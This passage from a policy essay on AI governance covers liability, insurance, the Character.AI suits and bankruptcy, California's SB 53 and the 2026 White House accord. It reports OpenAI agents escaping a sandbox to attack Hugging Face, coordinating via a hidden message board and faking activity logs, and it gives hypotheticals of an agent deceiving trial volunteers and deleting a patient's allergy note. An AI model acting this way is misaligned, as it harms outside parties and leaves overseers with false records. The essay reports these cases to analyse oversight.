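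A national licence can affect how long defenders have to prepare for a capability, though it cannot keep that capability from existing. Suppose a new American model is very good at finding software flaws, and a foreign open-weight model will match it in six months. A 45-day review takes up a quarter of that time, and software companies could use the model privately during the review to repair their products. If the authority refuses a public release, it can delay widespread misuse by up to six months. After that, criminals can use the foreign model, and the refusal mainly deprives law-abiding users of the American one. A refusal should therefore lapse unless the authority can justify it again, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would.

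Security conditions are useful even if no other country adopts them. If American developers have to protect their model weights from theft, foreign rivals must do more of the work themselves, which makes up for some of the time American developers lose to a review.

The effect of licensing on the race with China depends on which activity needs the licence. A developer waiting for permission to release one model can keep training the next, so the United States loses sales but little of its technical lead. Because training continues, a release licence also does little to reduce the danger that AI will escape control inside a laboratory. A training licence could reduce that danger, but any delay to American developers would give Chinese developers time to catch up.

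## Liability and insurance

A government can let AI companies choose their own precautions and hold them liable when their models hurt someone. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand. Courts judge harm that has already happened, unlike licensing officials, who have to judge a model before anyone knows what it will do.

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and its developer would have to pay for all of it. The expected cost is $10 million a year. A monitoring system that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk reduces that expected cost by $5 million a year, so the developer buys it. A second system that costs $4 million a year and halves the remaining risk saves only $2.5 million, so the developer does not buy it. That is also the right choice for society, since the second system costs more than the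 expected harm it prevents. Liability leads to this result without any official needing to know that either system exists. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, considers this a major advantage, because frontier developers know far more about their models than regulators do.

### One patient, three legal rules

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to tidy its records, and the agent deletes a note that a patient is allergic to penicillin. A nurse then gives the patient penicillin, and the allergic reaction causes brain damage that costs her $4 million in care and lost earnings. She can sue the clinic, but she also wants compensation from the company that developed the model.

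| Rule | What she must prove | The developer's best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury | It did what careful developers do |
| Product liability | The model was defective, and the defect caused her injury | No safer design was practical |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The developer's activity caused her injury, and the injury is of the kind that makes the activity dangerous | Ordinary software could have done the same |

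Weil thinks negligence is the only one of these rules that clearly applies to AI under current American law, and he expects most victims to lose under it. A developer that runs the standard training and tests would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. After a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, they would ask whether a developer tested its agent, but probably not whether anyone should have released it.

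A product liability claim focuses on the model rather than the developer's conduct. In many American states, though, the patient would have to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have kept her allergy note. She would need expert witnesses and access to the developer's records, which could use up much of the $4 million. The developer could also argue that software is a service, not a product.

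Strict liability already applies to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil wants courts to extend it to frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. A patient whose records an AI system deleted would then not have to prove carelessness. She could still lose, because ordinary database programs also delete records, so her loss may not come from a danger particular to AI. The rule fits better when a model does something nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

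The choice of rule also affects which models a developer releases. In the earlier example, a court would probably find that the developer had taken enough care by buying the first monitoring system. Under negligence, victims would bear the remaining $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for it, so a model that earned only $3 million a year would not be worth releasing.

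### Europe's new directive and America's competing bills

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cap damages.

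If the patient lived in Germany, she would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. But a court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and presume that the model was defective if the developer refused. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could also presume the defect or the link once she had shown that it was likely. The developer would remain responsible for defects its later updates introduced.

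A job applicant rejected by a biased program has no claim under this directive, which does not cover the loss of a job opportunity. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The applicant must therefore rely on equality, privacy and negligence laws, some of which differ between the 27 member states.

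In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law, and legislators disagree about which way to change it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from liability when doctors, lawyers and other professionals make mistakes using the developers' AI, as long as the developers publish information about how it works.

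Since January 2026, a California law has prevented defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone further by making developers strictly liable to people who were not using the AI, if a human who did the same thing would have been liable. The patient would have a strong claim under such a law, because she never used the agent and a clerk who carelessly deleted her allergy note would have been negligent.

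### The chatbot lawsuits

The best-known American cases concern chatbots and suicide. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product when considering claims about its design, and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

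Other families filed three suits against Character.AI and Google on one day in September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, had sued OpenAI a few weeks earlier. OpenAI denied that it caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use.

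According to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), Character.AI agreed early in 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused her son's death. Causation is hard to prove in such cases because a suicide usually has several causes, and the company can point to the others. Chat logs, which record exactly what the model wrote, help the families. Most victims of AI would have less evidence. For example, if criminals use AI to shut down a power station, the people who lose electricity may never find out which model the criminals used.

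The lawsuits seem to have changed Character.AI's conduct. CNN reports that the company added links to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. No regulator had chosen those precautions, although state officials and senators were also pressuring the company.

### What Character.AI's creditors can collect

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, mainly for reasons other than lawsuits. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that legal costs contributed, but that the company said its business was unsustainable even without them. In August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

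A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. People with claims become creditors. Lenders with collateral and the lawyers who run the case generally get paid first, and ordinary creditors, including injured people, share what remains in proportion to what the company owes them. If $20 million remained to cover $100 million of such claims, a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. (These figures are invented, and a settlement that the company has already paid is usually safe.)

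Character.AI had more than $50 million of debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its asset sales will bring in less cash than that. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the buyer of the app and the AI models. Its bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million, mostly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A judge will consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

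The company behind Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the contract Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction is conditional on the court finding that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the sale closes. If the judge agrees, the buyer can keep running the same models, while people already harmed by them can claim only against the proceeds of the sale.

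The threat of lawsuits made Character.ai harder to sell. According to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026), the company's banker blamed litigation and regulation for deterring buyers. By then, however, a lower price mainly hurt the creditors, including any injured users, because the people who had built the company had already taken money out. In August 2024 Google hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and licensed the company's technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which also let early investors cash out. Setzer had died that February, but his mother did not sue until October.

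This explains why plaintiffs also try to sue parties other than the company. Garcia sued Google and the founders as well, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Shazeer and De Freitas personally. A company's bankruptcy does not normally protect other defendants, so claims against them can be worth more than those against the company. Plaintiffs still have to show that an investor or founder was personally at fault, which is much harder than making a case against the company that ran the chatbot.

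People who discover an injury late may get no compensation. Character.ai does not treat its 163 million users as bankruptcy creditors and planned to notify them through blog posts and links in the app, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). Someone who stopped using the app after a breakdown could easily miss the deadline for claims.

State attorneys general have asked the judge in Character.AI's bankruptcy to exclude sensitive user data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) supports their request and cites a 2022 case in which federal regulators made the weight-loss company WW International destroy models built with children's data. Such an order works even if a company has no money. But the models are among the few things Character.AI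 can sell, so excluding them would leave less money for the people it injured.

### Harm larger than the company

Character.AI could not afford ordinary lawsuits for long. A frontier developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford many of them, but not a catastrophe. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has models with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its shareholders' expected loss is $500 million a year, or 5 per cent of the expected harm.

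This developer is judgment-proof for most of the harm it could cause. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $5 billion a year but the developer only $250 million, so the developer has no financial reason to take it. A precaution that limited the worst accident to $1 trillion would be worth $9 billion a year to society but nothing to the developer, because a $1 trillion accident would still bankrupt it.

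Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the developer would go bankrupt whether or not claimants had to prove carelessness. Executives might take precautions because they don't want to kill people, including themselves, but liability adds little to that motive. It gives them no further reason to prevent human extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

### Punitive damages for near misses

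Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In addition to facing strict liability, developers would pay large punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The paper describes this as a way to "pull forward" the expected liability.

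He gives the example of an AI agent that runs a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. It manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company can compensate them. But the agent also deceived people in a way its developer never intended, and a more capable agent might have hidden this tendency until it could escape human control. The court would therefore add damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

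The size of the award depends on how many near misses occur for every catastrophe. The $500 billion developer in the example cannot pay for $9.5 trillion of the harm. If 1,000 near misses occur for every catastrophe, the developer should pay an extra $9.5 billion for each near miss. The table below leaves out ordinary compensation and counts the $500 million that the developer already expects to lose in a catastrophe.

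| Near misses per catastrophe | How often a near miss happens | Punitive damages needed each time | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | every year | $9.5 billion | $10 billion |
| 100 | every 10 years | $95 billion | $10 billion |
| 10 | every 100 years | $950 billion, but it can pay only $500 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 1 | every 1,000 years | $9.5 trillion, but it can pay only $500 billion | $1 billion |

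With at least 19 near misses per catastrophe, the developer bears the full expected cost of the danger. A precaution that costs $2 billion would then save it $5 billion a year, so it would take the precaution. With ten near misses, the precaution would still save $2.75 billion. With only one, it would save $500 million, and the developer would not take it. If the harm were $100 trillion, the developer would bear the full expected cost only with at least 199 near misses per catastrophe. Weil accepts that his remedy would be too weak if near misses were rare, and says governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

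Current law does not allow awards of this size. The US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. If a near miss did $10 million of harm, the developer would pay at most $90 million in punitive damages, about a hundredth of the $9.5 billion needed in the table's first row. The limit comes from the Constitution, so legislators can't repeal it. They could write a statute that explains why larger awards are necessary, but the courts would have to accept it.

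Judges would also have to estimate the chance that a small accident could have become a catastrophe. If one expert puts it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $9.5 billion or $950 million depending on which estimate the court accepts, and nobody can check which is right. Weil thinks researchers should develop better methods for estimating such risks before courts need them.

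A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. In the table's first row, a filter that stopped 90 per cent of near misses would cut the expected cost from $10 billion to about $1.5 billion, even if the chance of catastrophe stayed the same. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, but replies that damages should be highest for accidents whose causes overlap with those of a catastrophe, so that a developer could avoid those accidents only by reducing the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but it requires courts to understand why models fail, and often even the developers don't understand this.

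Legal scholars Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on other people. The numbers support Weil's view for moderate harms, but they support his critics' view for the largest ones unless near misses turn out to be common and courts are willing to punish them severely.

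### Compulsory insurance and missing cover

A law could also require developers to carry liability insurance, as drivers must. Suppose a start-up worth $100 million has a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $100,000 a year because it can't lose more than it is worth. If it had to buy $10 billion of cover, the premium would be at least $10 million a year. An insurer that could recognise safer models would charge less for them, so a precaution that halved the risk could save the start-up $5 million a year.

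Harvard College's notice of a talk by Weil (2026) includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report by the legal research organisation LawAI, recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Both proposals would use premiums to perform some of a regulator's functions. However, US property and casualty insurers together have only about $1 trillion of capital, so they could insure a start-up but could not cover the losses from a $10 trillion catastrophe.

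Insurers have been wary even of much smaller risks. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that let general liability policies exclude injuries caused by generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. If the clinic's policy contained such a clause, its insurer might refuse a claim over the deleted allergy note.

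AI is hard to insure partly because the same model can fail for many customers at once. Fire insurers expect fires to happen at different times, so that premiums from all their customers can cover the few who have a fire. If 10,000 clinics use the same AI agent and an update makes it delete allergy notes, they could all make claims in the same week. Insurers also have few past AI losses on which to base premiums.

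Companies can buy some specialised cover for AI risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began to offer policies for losses from AI errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. LawAI expects cover for AI agents and cyberattacks to grow, while self-driving cars reduce the market for car insurance. But the amounts are small compared with the possible harm. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, and that one person familiar with the policy thought the figure was much lower.

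### Liability caps and the nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance when it started to build nuclear power plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy all the private insurance they could get, then about $60 million. The government promised another $500 million for each accident, and the law capped total liability at the sum of the two.

Today nuclear operators provide most of the money. Each site has $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to pay for anything beyond that. In a serious accident, operators also give up many of their usual defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

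A cap on AI liability would encourage investment and could guarantee quick payments to victims, but it would weaken the deterrent. With a $16 billion cap, the developer in the earlier example would expect to lose $16 million a year from a catastrophe instead of $500 million. Weil argues that caps make sense only if the main purpose of liability is compensation. He adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make the most advanced AI safe.

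The shared contributions are a more attractive part of the nuclear model. If four rivals each had to pay $50 billion after one developer's catastrophe, another $200 billion would be at stake. Each developer would have a reason to check the others' safety, and would know better than most regulators what to look for. But the five companies would still bear only 7 per cent of the expected $10 billion.

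The government could also charge developers for covering the rest. In the example, a fair price would be $9.5 billion a year, and a developer that halved the risk would pay half as much. Unlike punitive damages, this charge would not depend on near misses. But officials would have to estimate the risk in advance, and developers would lobby for a low estimate to reduce the charge. If the charge were too low, the government would be subsidising the most dangerous developers.

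### Ball's safe harbour

A safe harbour protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes combining one with private certification. The government would authorise several private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. A developer could choose one, submit to its oversight and prove that it met a higher standard of care than the law normally demands. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort when customers misused its models. Unlike a licence, certification would be optional, and developers that declined it would remain subject to ordinary law.

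Ball expects private bodies to adapt faster than a central regulator. He proposes that they examine whole companies, including their internal use of AI and their research practices, because developers now change their models almost weekly. The liability protection would not extend to civil rights or consumer protection law.

The protection also would not obviously cover an accident such as the Hugging Face attack, because no customer had asked the agents to break in. It matters most when a criminal uses a certified model. If a criminal used one to attack a hospital and caused $50 million in losses, the hospital could sue only the criminal, who would probably be abroad and unable to pay. The hospital would bear a loss that the developer might have been able to prevent.

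Certification bodies that compete for paying customers could also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to many risky mortgage securities sold by the banks that paid them. Ball includes safeguards against this kind of competition. Even with an honest certifier, a developer would have little financial reason to go beyond the certified standard. Weil's objection to relying on best practices applies here, because the best known methods may not be good enough.

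The appeal of Ball's bargain also depends on the liability developers would face without it. A developer that expects to win most negligence cases gains little from protection against them, so it may not seek certification. If courts or legislators adopted strict liability, the safe harbour would be worth far more. A compromise would be to give certified developers, instead of full protection, lower damages or a presumption that they took reasonable care. In 2025, California's Senate considered a bill along these lines, SB 813, which would have given certified developers a defence in some injury cases.

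### Useful models, free models and foreign developers

Strict liability could discourage some useful innovation, as many people worry, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Weil argues that developers would hold back only when the expected harm approached the benefits to them and their customers, which is when society should want them to. But they might also hold back models that would benefit society overall. Suppose a model would bring society $20 billion of benefits and cause $5 billion of expected harm, but its developer could earn only $2 billion from it. Society would gain from its release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $3 billion. A government could solve this by subsidising such models, which seems fairer than leaving the costs with the victims.

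Liability also gives developers too little reason to pay for safety research that rivals can copy, so Weil would support this research with prizes and public money. Liability does not work well either for harms spread thinly across society, such as AI propaganda that slightly changed millions of opinions, because nobody could easily sue over them.

Open-weight models raise two problems for liability. First, if someone uses a modified copy to hurt people, Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold the original developer liable, but the developer has little control over those copies, and the victim has to prove which model the attacker used. Second, an open release can help other companies catch up and make the leaders rush. Weil's example is Meta's 2024 release of Llama 3.1. If a rushed competitor then caused an accident, its victims could not realistically sue Meta.

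The European directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in the software. If the clinic's agent ran on Moonshot's K3, a German patient could sue the company that sold the agent, whether or not she could recover anything from Moonshot. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also lets victims sue its importer or authorised representative. If a clinic downloads the model itself, there may be no importer or representative to sue.

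American victims could sue a foreign developer too, but they could collect little if it had no assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's court judgments. The United States and China would struggle to agree on such a treaty while they compete over AI. In the meantime, a country could deny foreign developers access to its customers unless they carried local insurance. This would work for paid services but not for models that can be downloaded for free.

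Strict liability might put American developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. The disadvantage would be small if safety measures cost a few per cent of revenue, but large if courts awarded billions for near misses. Customers might also pay more for models whose developers accept liability for them. A government's own AI projects would largely escape such awards because states are generally immune from lawsuits unless they agree to be sued. Officials also worry more about elections than about damages.

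## Disclosure, audits and voluntary commitments

Courts, insurers and licensing officials can act only on what they know about a model, and most information about it stays inside the company that built it. Disclosure laws require developers to share some of that information but leave them free to train and release what they like. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify". The reasoning, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains it, is that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and acting too late if they wait, so a law should first produce evidence about the risks.

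### From a test at OpenAI to an office in Sacramento

The July attack on Hugging Face began as a test in which OpenAI measured how well its models could hack with their usual safety filters off. The way news of the attack reached a California official shows how easily a warning can get lost.

An AI company can overlook internal warnings. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that staff concerns about security went unheeded months earlier, while executives pushed for faster testing.

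California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model. One of the models in the attack was not yet on sale, so the law did not require a report on it. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must also regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The default interval is three months, so a bad result in June might not reach an official until September.

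SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the attack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Legislators created part of this gap through late amendments, which, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

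SB 53 doesn't require an outside auditor, but OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so even an honest company might have given investigators false records. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled the incident.

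If OpenAI had filed a report, the Office of Emergency Services would have had to review it, but the office cannot order a developer to change anything. It may pass reports on but does not have to, according to the Act's text as published by CounselStack. The public would not have seen the report, because the Act exempts it from California's public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley.

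A warning gets through only if a test reveals the danger, managers take it seriously, lawyers decide that the law covers it, and an official understands the report. If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success, the warning has a 41 per cent chance of getting through. A separate route with a 50 per cent chance, such as an employee who goes straight to the state, would raise this to about 70 per cent. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify and removed contractors altogether.

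### Duties in California, New York and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) attributes the resemblance to changes that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing the act in December 2025. The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover more developers and carry much larger fines than either state law.

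| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Almost the same, but only for models developed or operated in New York; exempts university research | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same | A summary of the training data |
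| What officials receive | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports and information about the company | Technical documents on request; risk assessments and incident reports for the most capable models |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
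| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

Koonin lists the RAISE Act among the laws that took effect in 2026, but its duties have not started. *From Transparency to Oversight*, by the law firm Kilpatrick, gives their start date as 1 July 2027, while other accounts give 1 January.

The EU's voluntary code, which OpenAI signed, specifically mentions cyberattacks involving a model and allows five days to report serious ones. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably have been reportable under the code, though not under California law. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

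The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking funding in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of that. SB 53's maximum was $10 million until the late amendments. Under the EU rules, a developer with $30 billion of annual turnover could be fined $900 million.

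### Federal attempts to override state laws

Illinois has also passed such a law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The Trump administration wants one national standard instead. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an order that December. O'Brien and Miller reported that it directed officials to list state laws for the Attorney General to challenge and threatened those states' access to broadband funding.

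An executive order can't repeal a state law, though, so Congress or a court would have to override it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so in a policy framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as a proposal, not an enacted law. At the end of September, Duball described Congress as at an impasse. SB 53 was still in force in November, when Ziosi published advice on how California should implement it.

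The threat that state laws will be overridden may matter less to developers than it seems, because the laws require nearly the same documents. A company that has written a safety framework to comply with California's law has already done most of the work needed to comply with New York's.

### Examiners inside the laboratory

Throughout the year, government examiners read large American banks' internal reports, question their managers and privately tell them what to fix. An article in the Wall Street Journal proposed supervising frontier developers the same way, and Koonin adopts much of the idea.

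In his version, developers would have to keep safety records covering what their models can do, how testers got around the safeguards, the results of safety evaluations, and what went wrong. A designated government body could read these records in confidence. It would stay in continuous contact with the developers and could require them to reduce a danger before it became a public crisis. Developers would not need approval before releasing a model.

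Having an examiner would fix several of the problems in the OpenAI case. The examiner would not have to wait for a quarterly summary or for somebody to get hurt, and could have asked about the irregular activity in May. Engineers might also be more candid with an examiner who keeps their answers confidential.

The power to require fixes is harder to separate from licensing than Koonin suggests. If an examiner demands a safeguard that takes six months to build, the examiner has blocked the release for six months, unless the developer can release the model anyway, in which case the demand is only advice. Koonin doesn't specify a penalty for refusing, so his proposal could turn out either way. His objection that developers could move abroad or publish their weights also applies to his own version. He responds with a more modest claim, that supervision would make developers accountable at home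 but would not restrain anyone elsewhere.

Banking also shows that examiners can see a problem and fail to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but not forced it to correct them in time. Because the findings were confidential, depositors and investors could not press the bank to act on them.

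New York comes closest to trying this model. Its RAISE Act creates an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after the industry's calls for a slowdown, President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX). The other three were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promises four layers of controls:

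- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

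The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law one day.

The Accord sets no penalties for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes, and it names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". The auditors report their findings to the company's own board, and none of the four layers sends them to the government or the public. In that respect the Accord gives officials less information than SB 53 does.

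On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set the first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the White House's list:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
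| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the Accord easier to check, because it is clear whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the board committee may meet before the standards have been used. Its first review can do little more than confirm that the company has hired people and written documents.

### Whether companies keep such promises

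In July 2023, seven companies made promises at the White House on matters such as outside testing and protecting model weights, and others joined later. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public statements showed that they had kept these promises. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, but a company that had good security and did not disclose it would also have scored badly.

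Companies have been less reliable about keeping promises to stop development. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it fell short of the company's standards. Companies seem to keep promises that delay them by weeks but rewrite those that could make them fall behind competitors.

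SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which is meant to make rewriting them harder. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

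Holding companies to their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise little and stay vague, because they are then less likely to break a commitment. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Koonin worries that his own record-keeping rules could become "compliance theater", in which companies produce the right documents without becoming any safer.

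### Who chooses the auditor

An outside audit can expose empty paperwork, but only if the auditor can risk losing the client's business. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. Congress responded by making independent directors responsible for hiring auditors, banning auditors from selling most consulting services to the same client, and creating a public board to inspect audit firms.

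The Accord's board committee resembles the first of these reforms, but the Accord has no counterpart to the other two. AI also has fewer qualified auditors than accounting, and they move between organizations. Since working on Ziosi's report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports. An auditor may therefore be judging a future employer, though this doesn't mean that any of these three people is biased.

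METR and Redwood at least published the limits they had accepted on their investigation, so readers could see what it left out. Requiring every auditor to do the same would take little effort and would embarrass companies that allow only a narrow inspection.

### Who acts on the facts

Disclosing a danger improves safety only if someone who learns of it can act on it. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) therefore argues that the Accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

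Supporters of disclosure can reply that other people act on the facts even when the regulator can't. After OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack, California's Attorney General opened an investigation and lawyers filed a class action under the state's computer crime law. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry safety pact. OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Insurers could use incident records to set premiums, which they now struggle to calculate. Even a voluntary promise can have legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can punish companies that deceive their customers. However, Duball notes that Trump left the commission out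 when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse.

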